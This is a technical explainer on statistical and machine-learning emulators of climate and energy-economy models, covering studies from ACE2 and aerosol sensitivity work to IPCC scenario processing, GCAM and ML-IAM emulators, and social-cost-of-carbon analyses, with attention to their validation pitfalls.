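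A model can get an average right because its errors cancel out. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, tested ACE2, cBottle and NeuralGCM with seas 2 K warmer. All three increased global rainfall by about as much as a physics-based model, roughly 3% per degree. They did less well at reproducing an abrupt change in how rain responds to moisture: tropical rain is usually light until the column of air above holds about 50 mm of water, and then it increases steeply. Warming should raise this threshold, but only NeuralGCM's shift, of about 10 mm, was comparable to the physics-based model's. All three models also increased rainfall too little in the wettest air. Too small a shift produces too much rain, so the two errors partly offset each other.

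### Two causes that rise together

One reason for these failures is that sea temperatures and CO2 have risen together, so historical data can't easily separate their effects. The rising Latin hypercube had a similar fault, because g always increased with G. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that ACE2 models given CO2 as an input seemed to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. Henn and colleagues excluded CO2 as an input partly because a network can use its rise to tell the date and learn when particular events, such as major El Niños, took place.

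Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied the problem with emulators of SHiELD, a physics-based simulator they could run to check the emulators' predictions. One earlier emulator, trained on stable climates with one, two and four times recent CO2, accurately reproduced an unseen climate with three times recent CO2. But when they suddenly quadrupled CO2, its atmosphere reached its final state within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed. Another, trained on historical simulations, cooled the land when the seas were 4 K warmer.

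They fixed this mainly by changing the design. In nine new five-year SHiELD simulations, sea temperatures rose by 1 K a year while CO2 jumped to a random level every 30 days, up to 16 times the recent concentration. A new emulator trained on old and new simulations had a typical error of only 0.22 K when mapping the response to a 4 K rise in sea temperature. It used about 90 simulated years of training data, compared with 120 and 132 for the two earlier emulators. A version trained on the same amount of data but without the random-CO2 runs did clearly worse.

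The repair turned most of the extrapolation into interpolation, because the new simulations included seas up to 5 K warmer. But ACE2.1 had no CO2 input and still cooled the land, so the problem of separating CO2 from sea temperature can't fully explain the other failures. Henn and colleagues suspect that the network's design also matters.

The new emulator also had a fault that short tests would have missed. It ran stably for 1,000 simulated years in three of four climates. In the fourth, stratospheric water vapour fell almost to zero in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years, for reasons Clark and colleagues don't yet know.

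### Safeguards

The simplest warning sign is a setting's distance from the runs. For a Gaussian process, a convenient measure of this distance is the share of the original variance that remains at the setting, 1 − cᵀC⁻¹c. It is 1.8% at g = 1.5, 13% at g = 0.5 and 100% at g = 10. A researcher could flag every setting where this share is larger than at any held-out run that the emulator predicted well. But the share depends on the length-scale. With a length-scale of 2, it is only 0.6% at g = 0.5, so it is also worth checking how far each influential input lies outside the range of the runs.

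Some checks on an emulator need no further simulator runs. In the simulator, faster growth always shortens the wait, but the three-run emulator's predicted wait rises with g below about 0.6 and above about 2.8. A plot would show this error. Other outputs have known signs, limits or totals that an emulator's predictions should match.

The next safeguard is a wider design, which should extend somewhat beyond the settings of interest and vary related inputs separately. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) would require an AI climate model to take causes such as CO2 as explicit inputs that can vary independently, and would test it on extremes and imagined histories. The paper also describes a way to widen the data without new simulations. Snow depends on temperature, humidity and snowfall, and today's range of latitudes and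 altitudes plausibly covers the conditions a warmer world will bring. A snow model that learns from those inputs may not need to extrapolate, even though the climate as a whole is new.

Researchers can also build known limits into the emulator's trend, since a Gaussian process returns to its trend far from the runs. Emulating the logarithm of the wait prevents negative predictions. If researchers know that growth can't exceed 4 orders of magnitude a year, a trend of 12/min(g, 4) gives the right answer at every value of g. The limit has to come from the simulator's code or knowledge of the subject, because a guessed limit can be as misleading as no limit.

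The most reliable safeguard is to run the simulator at the setting that matters. Lawrence suggests doing this automatically whenever the emulator's uncertainty is too high. In the three-run example, that rule would trigger a run at g = 10 but might not at g = 0.5, where the standard deviation is only 1.5 years. A single run at g = 0.5 would return 24 years and reveal the error. So the decision to run the simulator should also depend on the distance from existing runs and on how much a wrong answer would matter.

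## Emulators in climate modelling

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes that are often more than 100 kilometres wide. Clouds, raindrops and soot particles are far smaller, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas. These formulas contain uncertain numbers, such as how large a particle must be before rain removes it. Modellers have usually tuned these numbers a few at a time and settled on one value for each. In a *perturbed parameter ensemble*, they instead vary all the uncertain numbers together, usually with a Latin hypercube design, and run the same model at each setting. Such ensembles rarely exceed a few hundred runs, so researchers fit emulators to them.

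Many of these studies concern aerosols, the tiny particles from smokestacks, fires, volcanoes and sea spray. Cloud droplets form on them, so clouds in dirty air tend to have more droplets and reflect more sunlight. Scientists measure the effect as a *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A negative forcing cools the planet. Aerosols have offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases, but nobody knows exactly how much.

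### London and the Pacific

*Emulation of a complex global aerosol model to quantify sensitivity* (Lee, Carslaw and colleagues, 2011) varied eight inputs of GLOMAP, a model of how particles form, grow and leave the air. The 80 runs, ten per input, took nearly 15 days on 32 processor cores. The standard sampling scheme for Sobol indices, with a sample size of 10,000, would have taken 49 years on the same cores.

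They emulated the number of particles able to seed cloud droplets in June 2000, in one grid box over London and another over the Pacific:

| | London | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per cubic centimetre | 647 | 57 |
| Standard deviation due to the eight inputs | 106 | 14 |
| Standard deviation due to the emulator | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Variance from inputs acting alone | 95% | 80% |
| Most important input | Sulphur emissions (79%) | Size at which particles start to grow inside clouds (70%) |

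An earlier study varied the same eight inputs one at a time. That works reasonably well in London, where interactions account for only 5% of the variance. In the Pacific, the size above which rain removes particles explains 2% of the variance on its own but 12% when its interactions are included. Interactions account for around 40% of the variance above about 4 km in the Pacific.

Lee and colleagues tested the emulators on 24 new simulator runs. For London, 23 fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals. The exception, a run with every input at its lowest value, produced far more particles than predicted. The team ran eight more settings in that corner, with all inputs in the bottom 5% of their ranges, and judged the simulator's behaviour there unphysical. The simulated air contained so few particles that sulphuric acid vapour had little to condense on, so it formed huge numbers of new particles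 instead. The corner makes up about 4 parts in 100 billion of the input space, and removing the nearest run from those used to fit the emulator hardly changed the results.

### The clean air of 1750

Carslaw, Lee and colleagues extended the method to 28 inputs, with ranges chosen by experts, in *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing* (2013). They ran the model at each of 168 settings, once with the human emissions of 1750 and once with those of 2000. The difference between the two runs gives the forcing from brighter clouds. Sampling the emulator gave an average forcing of −1.16 W/m², with a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.7.

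Natural emissions, such as volcanic sulphur, sea spray and a sulphur gas from marine life, accounted for 45% of the variance in this forcing, and human emissions accounted for 34%. This is surprising because nearly all the natural emissions were the same in both years and so caused no forcing themselves.

They matter because clouds respond most strongly to extra particles when the air is clean. Carslaw and colleagues illustrate this with a formula for the number of droplets N in a cloud whose air holds c suitable particles per cubic centimetre:

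N = 375 × (1 − exp(−0.0025c))

The extra sunlight reflected is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of today's N to its 1750 value. Suppose c has risen from 50 to 100 since 1750. An error in natural emissions shifts both numbers by the same amount, say 15. An error in a process, such as the rate at which particles settle out of the air, changes both by the same percentage, say 30%.

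| Case | Particles, 1750 and today | Droplets, 1750 and today | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 50 and 100 | 44 and 83 | 1.88 |
| Natural emissions too low | 35 and 85 | 31 and 72 | 2.28 |
| Natural emissions too high | 65 and 115 | 56 and 94 | 1.67 |
| Settling too fast | 35 and 70 | 31 and 60 | 1.92 |
| Settling too slow | 65 and 130 | 56 and 104 | 1.85 |

The error in natural emissions makes the forcing about nine times as uncertain as the error in settling does, because the error in settling nearly cancels out. A model can therefore match every measurement of today's polluted air and still have the wrong forcing, since the error lies in the air of 1750, which nobody can measure. Carslaw and colleagues suggest that some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove.

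The 45% natural share depends on the input ranges, as any Sobol index does. It is probably an underestimate, because the range for human sulphur emissions, from 40% below the standard estimate to 50% above it, was wide compared with recent inventories. In a test for June only, moving the baseline year from 1750 to 1850 raised the share due to human emissions from 38% to 46%. The study covered one aerosol model and one effect on clouds, so it leaves out differences between models.

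### Observations that the model could not match together

Observations of real clouds can help rule out some settings. In *Identifying climate model structural inconsistencies allows for tight constraint*, Regayre, Deaconu and colleagues (2023) varied 37 inputs in the atmosphere of the UK Earth System Model, a much more complete simulator. They ran 221 settings, used emulators to discard settings that disagreed with basic observations, and ran 221 new ones spread across what was left. Emulators fitted to the second batch then predicted the results of 1 million settings, which the paper calls *variants*.

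The team compared the variants with 450 quantities derived from satellite data, such as the monthly amount of water in North Atlantic clouds. For each quantity they kept at least the 5,000 closest variants (0.5% of the total). The same share of the 221 simulator runs would have been a single run, too few to tell whether variants that match one observation tend to match another.

Variants of the climate model that matched the November droplet count in the North Atlantic also matched the observed cloud cover and reflected sunlight in nearly every month, but they missed the clouds' water content, thickness and droplet size in most months. Variants that matched the water content missed cloud cover, sunlight and droplet size. No setting of the 37 inputs matched both groups of observations at once, which suggests a fault in the model's code. Regayre and colleagues suspect the rain scheme, in which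 rain removes water from a cloud without a consistent effect on the number of droplets.

The comparison also led the team to suspect an error in the satellite data for April cloud cover, because matching almost any other observation, including cloud cover in most other months, made the April fit worse.

They then kept the 225 quantities that were consistent with the droplet counts and searched for the combination that most narrowed the range of the cloud part of the forcing. The best single quantity, the difference in droplet counts between the northern and southern hemispheres in August, cut that range by about 44%. Thirteen quantities together cut it by nearly 70%, and adding more widened it again. The 90% range for total aerosol forcing shrank by more than half, from between −1.8 and 0.9 W/m² to between −1.3 and −0.1 W/m².

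The new range is probably too narrow as an estimate of the real forcing. The team chose observations for how much they narrowed the range, left out those that conflicted, and made no explicit allowance for satellite errors. They describe the result as the tightest constraint possible with an imperfect model, and say that a better model could move its centre. The lower end is more convincing, because estimates made by a very different method, inferring the forcing from observed warming, put it between −1.8 and −1.3.

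### Errors that retuning removed

A *structural* error is one that no choice of inputs can remove without making something more important worse. Removing it takes new code or a finer grid, so modellers need to know whether an error is structural before they start that work. HadCM3, an older model of atmosphere and ocean from the UK's Hadley Centre, simulates too strong a current around Antarctica, which is a well-known candidate for a structural error.

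In *History matching for exploring and reducing climate model parameter space*, Williamson, Goldstein and colleagues (2013) applied history matching to the climate model HadCM3 using a 10,000-member ensemble. According to Williamson's slides *Discrepancy Quantification* (2013), four observations ruled out about 56% of the input space. The observations were global average temperature, global average rainfall, and the north-south contrast and seasonal cycle in northern hemisphere temperatures.

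In a follow-up study, *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching* (2014), Williamson, Blaker and colleagues searched the settings that had not been ruled out and found some that gave a realistic Antarctic current, so the error could result from poor tuning. Adding a constraint on North Atlantic sea temperatures left about 1% of the original input space.

The new settings might correct the current only by introducing an error elsewhere that offsets the original one, as the calibrated inputs did in O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction. Williamson and colleagues examined a run without the original error and found that it was also more realistic in several other respects, including ocean salinity, global rainfall, winds and air pressure. This makes offsetting errors less likely, though the evidence comes from one run.

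Modellers could easily have missed these settings because they usually tune one process at a time by changing one or two inputs, often in the atmosphere or ocean alone. In HadCM3, certain ocean and atmosphere inputs had to change together. Random guessing would find the surviving region about once in 100 tries, and a search along one input at a time might never reach it.

Whether an error counts as structural also depends on what the modellers care about most and how large an error they will tolerate. Williamson and colleagues required realistic temperatures and rainfall before they looked at the current. If no setting had passed both tests, they would have called the error in the current structural, even if the current was realistic at settings with bad temperatures. They had no budget for a new batch of HadCM3 runs inside the final 1%, so the results there are largely the emulators' predictions.

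For models that are too slow for even a hundred runs, one recommendation is to emulate a coarser version first and then correct the emulator with a few runs of the full model. A study did this for 200 years of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, using 16 runs of HadCM3 and a large ensemble of runs of a coarser version, FAMOUS. FAMOUS seems to have an error that retuning can't remove, since the settings that best reproduce the Amazon forest are incompatible with those that best reproduce other forests.

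### An emulator for every grid box

The aerosol studies mostly emulated averages over the globe or large regions, which can hide the causes of uncertainty, as the contrast between London and the Pacific shows. Ghosh and Regayre (2026), in *Optimizing Gaussian process emulation and generalized additive model fitting*, reused the ensemble of 221 runs from the UK model and fitted a separate Gaussian process to every grid box over Europe for every month. With 833 boxes and 12 months, they needed 9,996 emulators for a single output, the concentration of sulphuric acid.

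They sampled each emulator at 1 million settings. To find out which inputs mattered in each box, they then fitted a *generalized additive model*, which is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the 37 inputs. The variance of each curve measures the importance of its input.

Extending this to the whole globe would take about a million emulators to cover three outputs at monthly resolution in each of the model's 27,648 grid boxes. In the original workflow, 100 emulators took 6,177 seconds, so a million would take roughly two years. Ghosh and Regayre cut the time for 100 emulators to 154 seconds, mainly by running up to 200 fits at once and avoiding slow reading and writing of files. The time for the whole analysis of 100 boxes, including the additive models, fell from 4 hours 40 minutes to 11 minutes, with almost identical results.

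The speed-up makes global maps of the causes of uncertainty practical, but an additive model leaves out interactions. The omission probably matters little over polluted parts of Europe but could matter much more over remote oceans, where Lee and colleagues found that interactions caused a fifth of the variance at the surface and a larger share at higher altitudes.

### Simple physical models and the IPCC

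Another kind of climate emulator consists of a few physical equations. The two best known are FaIR and MAGICC, which calculate global average warming from a history of emissions. Scientists adjust the numbers in the equations until the results match those of a large climate model or fall within a range that experts have agreed on.

FaIR divides each tonne of carbon dioxide among four pools that empty at different rates, from a few years to effectively never. With commonly used values, about 41% of the gas is still in the air after a century. FaIR also slows the removal as the land and ocean warm and fill with carbon. The concentration of each gas determines its forcing, and the forcing drives the temperature. A simple version of the temperature step has two layers:

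C × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − D)

K × dD/dt = γ(T − D)

T is the warming of the surface and upper ocean, D is the warming of the deep ocean, and C and K are the heat capacities of the two layers. F is the forcing. λ is the extra heat lost to space for each degree of surface warming, and γ sets how fast heat flows into the deep ocean.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.9 W/m². Suppose that each degree of surface warming sends an extra 1.3 W/m² out to space (λ) and, while the deep ocean is still cold, 0.7 W/m² into the deep ocean (γ). The surface then warms to about 3.9/(1.3 + 0.7) = 2.0 °C, which takes a decade or so. As the deep ocean warms over several centuries, the flow of heat into it stops, and the surface reaches 3.9/1.3 = 3.0 °C.

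These equations keep track of heat and carbon, so their predictions outside the range of the fitted runs don't return to an average, as those of a Gaussian process with a constant trend do. They can still be wrong there if, for example, λ changes as the planet warms. MAGICC is older and more detailed. It treats land and ocean separately in each hemisphere and divides the ocean into many layers.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, relied on such emulators in its sixth assessment report of 2021 and 2022. Some of the newest climate models simulated more warming than other evidence supports. The most sensitive gave more than 5 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C. The IPCC's physical scientists therefore weighted the models' projections by how well they matched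 past warming, and combined the results with projections from a two-layer emulator calibrated to the assessed range of climate sensitivity.

The working group on cutting emissions had a different problem. Research teams had submitted more than 3,000 scenarios, far too many for a full climate model. The group processed them in four steps:

1. It adjusted each scenario's emissions to agree with recent historical data.
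2. It estimated the emissions of any gases that the scenario left out.
3. It ran MAGICC 600 times for each scenario, with 600 sets of inputs that together reproduced the warming and uncertainty assessed by the physical scientists. It also ran FaIR as a comparison.
4. It sorted the scenarios by the share of runs that stayed below thresholds such as 1.5 °C and 2 °C.

The group classified 1,202 scenarios this way, which took more than 700,000 MAGICC runs. It placed 97 in the strictest category, in which warming is more likely than not to be below 1.5 °C in 2100 after little or no overshoot. A scenario's chance of staying below a threshold is calculated as the share of its 600 MAGICC runs that do so. This includes uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions, but not about whether the world will follow the scenario. It also doesn't account for any error that all 600 runs share.

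### ClimateBench and pattern scaling

FaIR and MAGICC don't produce maps of warming or rainfall. The traditional way to add them is *linear pattern scaling*, which fits a straight line for each grid box:

local change = a + b × global average warming

If b is 2 at a place in the Arctic, 1.5 °C of global warming adds 3 °C there.

Machine-learning researchers have tried to improve on this with neural networks that go directly from emissions to maps, unlike the networks in the previous section, which simulate the atmosphere step by step. Watson-Parris, Rao and colleagues (2022) set up a standard test in *ClimateBench v1.0*, using simulations from a Norwegian climate model. An emulator receives emissions of carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and soot, and predicts yearly maps of temperature, the gap between day and night temperatures, average rainfall and heavy rainfall. The main test is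 a medium-emissions scenario that the emulator was not trained on.

*The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tested linear pattern scaling on a benchmark where deep networks had led the rankings. Pattern scaling needs only two numbers per grid box for each output, but it beat ClimaX, a network with about 100 million parameters, on three of the four outputs.

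The straight-line method's good result for temperature was expected, since local temperatures rise nearly in line with the global average. Rainfall responds less regularly, so a flexible network should have had an advantage there. Lütjens and colleagues traced its lack of one to natural variability. Rainfall varies by chance from year to year, and ClimateBench averages only three simulations of each scenario, so much of that variation remains in the maps. A flexible network can fit the variation as if it were a response to emissions, while a straight line mostly averages it out.

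Chance variation in the test maps also hides real differences between emulators. Suppose two emulators have typical errors of 0.2 and 0.3 relative to the true average response, and a single simulation typically differs from that response by 1.0. Averaging three simulations leaves chance variation of 0.58, so the measured errors are 0.61 and 0.65, a gap of 6% when the true gap is 50%. Averaging 50 simulations reduces the chance variation to 0.14, and the measured errors are then 0.24 and 0.33, which are easy to tell apart.

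Lütjens and colleagues therefore built a new test from a German climate model with 50 simulations per scenario. Pattern scaling was still more accurate for temperature, but a neural network could now beat it for rainfall. Both tests resemble interpolation, because the unseen scenario lies between higher and lower ones in the training data. A harder test would use a scenario in which soot and sulphur emissions fall in one region while they rise in another. The global average would be a poor guide to local changes in that scenario, so a network that uses maps of emissions should have its largest advantage there.

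## Emulators in energy and climate-economy modelling

The climate simulators in the previous section take emissions as an input. Energy and economic models project those emissions by calculating how much energy people will use, what will supply it and what it will cost. An *integrated assessment model* joins a model of this kind to a model of a physical system such as the climate. One run can take from a few minutes to eight hours, so a team with many questions has to run the model thousands of times or fit an emulator.

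### Paying for 4,726 runs

The *Rhodium Climate Outlook* (2023), from the research firm Rhodium Group, projects emissions and warming to 2100 using a Latin hypercube of 4,726 runs of a global energy model. The model splits the world into 16 regions and estimates each region's demand for energy from its income, population and energy prices. An optimiser then picks the cheapest mix of power plants and clean fuels to meet the demand, and the model repeats the calculation until supply and demand match. The uncertain inputs include economic growth, population, oil and gas prices and the cost of clean technology.

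Rhodium Group's 2024 climate outlook took 4,950 model runs, according to *The Rhodium Climate Outlook*, a case study by GAMS, which supplied the cloud service. Each run takes about three hours, so one machine would need 19 months. Rhodium Group rented enough cloud computers to do 1,200 runs at a time, which cuts the total to about 12 hours if nothing goes wrong. GAMS says buying equivalent hardware would have cost more than $1 million. GAMS repeatedly used up every machine of the type it needed in one Amazon data-centre zone.

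Because it needed so many runs, Rhodium Group also saved computing by dividing each year in the electricity module into 12 blocks of time instead of the 36 available. Coarser blocks blur the differences between sunny and dark hours, which matter for solar power and batteries, and more runs can't correct that error. Running the 36-block version fewer times and fitting an emulator might have reduced it.

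Rhodium Group then ran each emissions path through FaIR, the simple climate model from the previous section, with seven sets of climate inputs drawn at random from 2,237. This gave about 33,000 climate runs. Larsen, Pitt and colleagues (2023), in *Rhodium Climate Outlook*, report average emissions of 41.4 billion tonnes in 2050 (90% range 33 to 51 billion) and average warming of 2.8 °C by 2100 (90% range 2.0 to 4.0 °C). They put the chance of staying below 2 °C at less than 5% unless climate policy accelerates.

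That range implies a standard deviation of about 5.5 billion tonnes. With 4,726 random runs, sampling error is about 0.08 billion tonnes for the average and 0.2 for each end of the range. With 500 runs, the errors would be about 0.25 and 0.5, still small compared with a range 18 billion tonnes wide. About a tenth of the runs would therefore have been enough to estimate the average and the range, even without an emulator. The full set is more useful for studying rare combinations of inputs and for working out which inputs matter.

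### Variance shares from a straight-line fit

To find out which inputs matter, Rhodium Group fitted a linear regression to the runs and used its coefficients to divide up the variance in emissions:

| Source of variance in emissions | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 64% | 61% |
| Fossil fuel prices | 11% | 6% |
| Cost of renewable energy | 5% | 4% |
| Population | 0% | 3% |
| Remainder, labelled "interaction" | 20% | 26% |

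The label on the last row is doubtful, because a straight-line fit misses curvature in the response to a single input as well as interactions between inputs. In the running example, with growth between 0.5 and 3 orders of magnitude a year, a linear regression leaves 21% of the variance in y = G/g unexplained. The interaction between G and g accounts for 10 percentage points of that, and the curvature in g accounts for the other 11. Treating the whole remainder as interaction would roughly double the estimate of the interaction's share.

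An emulator fitted to the same 4,726 runs could separate the two without new simulations. It could also show how the shares change under a narrower range for economic growth. Emulation can therefore be useful even after a team has finished all its runs.

Larsen and colleagues attribute 68% of the variance in 2100 warming to climate sensitivity (the warming caused by a given rise in greenhouse gases) and 23% to emissions. These shares add up to 91%, but the regression behind them explains only 73% of the variance. Such shares add up to the explained total only when the inputs vary independently. FaIR's climate inputs probably don't, because scientists selected the 2,237 sets for matching past observations as a group, which may explain the difference. Climate sensitivity is clearly the larger source of variance, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

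### The GCAM emulator

Holmes, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning*, fitted a neural network to GCAM, an open-source model that links energy, water, land and the climate across 32 regions. They took 12 inputs, including the costs of solar, wind and nuclear power, from an earlier study that had set each one to a high or low value, giving 4,096 combinations. Holmes and colleagues let nine of the inputs take any value in between and ran GCAM at 4,096 settings chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. They used 80% of the runs for fitting and the rest for tuning and testing.

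The emulator predicts 44 quantities, such as coal use and the price of electricity, in each region at 16 dates from 2025 to 2100. That makes 22,528 outputs, and the emulator produces them at least a thousand times faster than GCAM. The median R² on the test runs is 0.998.

Holmes and colleagues also tested whether the emulator responds to each input as GCAM does. They ran GCAM at another 4,000 settings, which included small changes to one input at a time, and did not use these runs to fit the emulator. For each pair of input and output, they averaged the squared slope of the output with respect to the input over the input space and scaled it by the standard deviations of the two. The R² between the emulator's sensitivities and GCAM's was 0.812.

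A "what if" question compares two runs, and an emulator with small errors in each run can have an error in the difference that is large relative to the difference. An R² of 0.998 means a typical error of about 4.5% of the output's standard deviation, which is about five weeks for the wait y = G/g over its usual ranges. If growth rises from 2 to 2.1 orders of magnitude a year when the gap is 7, the true wait falls by two months. If the emulator's errors at the two settings are unrelated, the typical error in the difference is about seven weeks, nearly as large as the effect. If growth instead rises from 2 to 3, the wait falls by 14 months, and an error of seven weeks is small by comparison.

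Errors at neighbouring settings are usually similar and partly cancel when a slope is calculated, which is probably why the slopes agree as well as they do. But the network is built from piecewise-linear units, so its slope changes in sudden steps. The fitting runs were also spread thinly over 12 inputs and contained no closely spaced pairs. Including some of the 4,000 paired runs in the fitting would be an obvious improvement.

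Agreement was much better after averaging the sensitivities over any two of years, regions and quantities, with R² between 0.989 and 0.995. The emulator is therefore more reliable for estimating how a cheaper technology affects a quantity worldwide than how it affects one product in one region in 2045. Even these high scores ignore the direction of the effect, because squaring a slope removes its sign. An emulator that had the correct size for every effect but wrongly showed cheaper wind power increasing coal use would still score perfectly.

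The tax on bioenergy, the shift to electricity and the limits on CO2 emissions stayed as on/off inputs, so the slope test covers only the other nine. Users can compare results with and without the emissions limits, but no run used a half-strength limit. For policy questions, this limitation matters more than the difference between 0.998 and 0.812.

### Learning from submitted scenarios

Holmes and colleagues could run GCAM at whatever inputs they chose. *ML-IAM v1.0* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used the IPCC's database of scenarios that research teams had already submitted. The database holds 3,131 scenarios from 188 versions of integrated assessment models, in more than 95 families. Discarding incomplete records left 23,365 time series, each covering one model, scenario and region. The emulators take 42 inputs, such as GDP, population and carbon price, plus labels for the region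 and model family. They predict three greenhouse gases and energy production from six sources in five-year steps.

Shin and colleagues compared boosted trees with two neural networks designed for time series, a recurrent network and a transformer. For CO2 emissions, the trees reached an R² of 0.981, the recurrent network 0.944 and the transformer 0.301. The trees' average R² over all nine outputs was 0.97. The trees produce 2,000 scenarios in 50 seconds.

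The comparison between methods is weak evidence against neural networks. In the journal's public review of *ML-IAM v1.0*, an anonymous referee pointed out that the transformer's layers were very small and that its hyperparameter search had only 20 trials, compared with 50 for the trees. Shin and colleagues also filled gaps in the networks' data with median values, while the trees could handle missing values directly. The referee attributed the transformer's poor score to these choices but still recommended publication with revisions.

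The R² of 0.97 also needs careful interpretation, because Shin and colleagues pooled regions of very different sizes, from single countries to the whole world. Much of an emulator's R² then comes from distinguishing large regions from small ones. Suppose half the data come from a region that emits 40 units on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and half from one that emits 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Predicting each region's average every time gives an R² of 0.88 without using any information about the scenarios.

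The trees also have the advantage of receiving a scenario's true emissions for its first two time steps, after which they continue from their own predictions. The most important inputs were emissions five years earlier, which push the prediction up, and emissions ten years earlier, which push it down, so the trees in effect extend the recent trend. This works well because most scenarios follow smooth paths, but someone creating a new scenario has no true emissions to start from.

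Shin and colleagues split the data between fitting and testing by series, so the fitting data could include a test scenario's results for other regions, as well as similar scenarios from the same study. This resembles the mistake of splitting replications of one setting between fitting and testing. Holding out whole studies or model families would be a harder and more informative test.

### Designed and collected runs

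In a designed experiment, one team chooses settings that cover the input space and vary the inputs separately. In the database, many teams chose settings to answer their own questions, so popular questions have hundreds of scenarios and unpopular ones have none. Inputs that belong to the same story about the future also tend to vary together.

Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions by 10% and a subsidy for clean technology cuts them by another 10%. If every team that assumed the carbon price also assumed the subsidy, and the database records only the price, an emulator will attribute the whole 20% to the price. It will predict held-out scenarios from the database perfectly, since those also combine the two policies. But a government that introduced the carbon price alone would get half the predicted cut. A single run with the price and no subsidy would reveal the error, whereas more scenarios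 of the same kind or a better algorithm would not.

This problem could plausibly arise with the IPCC database, where more than half of the variables appear in fewer than 10% of the scenarios. Shin and colleagues note that the database rarely includes policy inputs such as technology subsidies or carbon phase-out dates. All three of their emulators also relied on whether certain technology variables were missing. Newer models tend to include technologies that older ones lack, so a gap in the data helps identify which model produced the scenario, which improves the emulator's score but has nothing to do with how the energy system works.

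A second referee raised a related problem, that the emulator's inputs don't include the *carbon budget*, a cap on total emissions. Many integrated assessment models look for the cheapest path within that cap. In one plotted example, emissions seem to settle at zero in either the original or the emulated path and go well below zero in the other, which would require removing CO2 from the air on a large scale.

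The emulator built by Shin and colleagues can imitate only the model families in the database, although they state that it can make predictions for any family. For a scenario that a family never ran, the prediction is a guess about what that model would have produced. These guesses could help fill gaps in the database or screen ideas before running a full model. They are poor evidence about an untried policy, because the test data contain only policies that had already been modelled. To test the emulator on new policies, researchers would have to run some of the original models at settings that no team had submitted.

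### What drives the social cost of carbon

The *social cost of carbon* is the total future damage from emitting a little more CO2, usually given per tonne and in today's money. Governments can use it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. In *Deep uncertainty quantification*, Friedl, Kübler and colleagues (2021) asked which uncertain inputs cause most of the variation in this number.

Their simulator extends DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. An imaginary planner chooses how much of the world's output to consume, invest or spend on cutting emissions. In this version the planner faces random shocks and the risk of a climate tipping point. The planner also doesn't know the climate sensitivity and updates an estimate of it with Bayes' rule as temperatures change.

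This kind of model is slow because the planner's best choice today depends on the best response to every possible future. Solving a comparable model once has taken more than 100,000 processor hours. A sensitivity analysis needs at least a thousand solutions, which at that rate would take one processor over 11,000 years.

Friedl and colleagues used two emulators. The first is a neural network that takes the state of the economy and climate, together with the uncertain parameters, and returns the planner's choices. They trained it until its choices satisfied the model's equations at a very large number of points, so they didn't have to solve the model separately for each set of parameters. They then used the network to simulate the social cost of carbon at a modest number of parameter settings and fitted the second emulator, a Gaussian process, to the results. The Gaussian process is fast enough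 to run the thousands of evaluations needed to compute Sobol indices. The whole calculation takes minutes to hours on a laptop.

The held-out runs used to test the Gaussian process come from the neural network, so they can't be used to detect the network's own errors. Checking the network requires measuring how closely its choices satisfy the model's equations, especially in extreme states that the simulations rarely reach.

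Most of the variation in the social cost of carbon came from climate sensitivity and from the *damage function*, the formula that turns warming into economic losses. Friedl and colleagues calculated both Sobol indices and *Shapley values*, which split each interaction equally among the inputs involved, so the shares add up to 100%. In the running example, G's share is 61% and g's is 39%.

The planner resolves its uncertainty about climate sensitivity in about a decade and then accepts higher temperatures, but the November 2023 draft gives conflicting accounts of how this learning affects the social cost of carbon. The abstract reports a slight decrease, while the introduction says in one place that learning can cut the cost by about half and in another that it raises the cost substantially. Only the finding about the two main sources of variance is consistent throughout the draft.

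### Findings about the world and about the models

The importance of climate sensitivity is the result best supported by observations. Rhodium Group used 2,237 sets of climate inputs drawn from a million FaIR simulations of 1750 to 2019. IPCC scientists had kept only the sets that agreed with evidence on past warming, ocean heat and CO2. The remaining spread in climate sensitivity is therefore roughly the uncertainty that this evidence leaves. FaIR has no tipping points, however, so the true uncertainty about the climate could be larger.

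Economic growth matters in these results partly because both Rhodium Group's model and GCAM calculate energy demand from GDP and population. GDP per person was by far the largest source of variance in Rhodium Group's emissions, with a 64% share. In GCAM, a single input sets both GDP and population, and it had a strong effect on many of the outputs. The result is plausible because rich countries do use more energy, but the 64% share depends on how wide a range of growth rates the modellers allowed and on how climate policy responds to income. Rhodium Group projects policy with a regression on about 50 countries from 2000 to 2020, in which richer countries adopted more climate policy and countries that relied on fossil fuels adopted less. The projections assume that this relationship lasts until 2100.

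The damage function has much less evidence behind it, because nobody has observed a modern economy at 3 or 4 °C of warming. Friedl and colleagues used one formula from Nordhaus and a much more pessimistic one from the economist Martin Weitzman. Their finding shows that better evidence on damages would greatly narrow the model's range for the social cost of carbon, but not which formula is more accurate.

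All of ML-IAM's data are model output, so its 0.97 does not measure how well it predicts real emissions. Shin and colleagues would like future emulators to learn from real emissions, but they consider the usable record, typically 1990 to 2020, too short.

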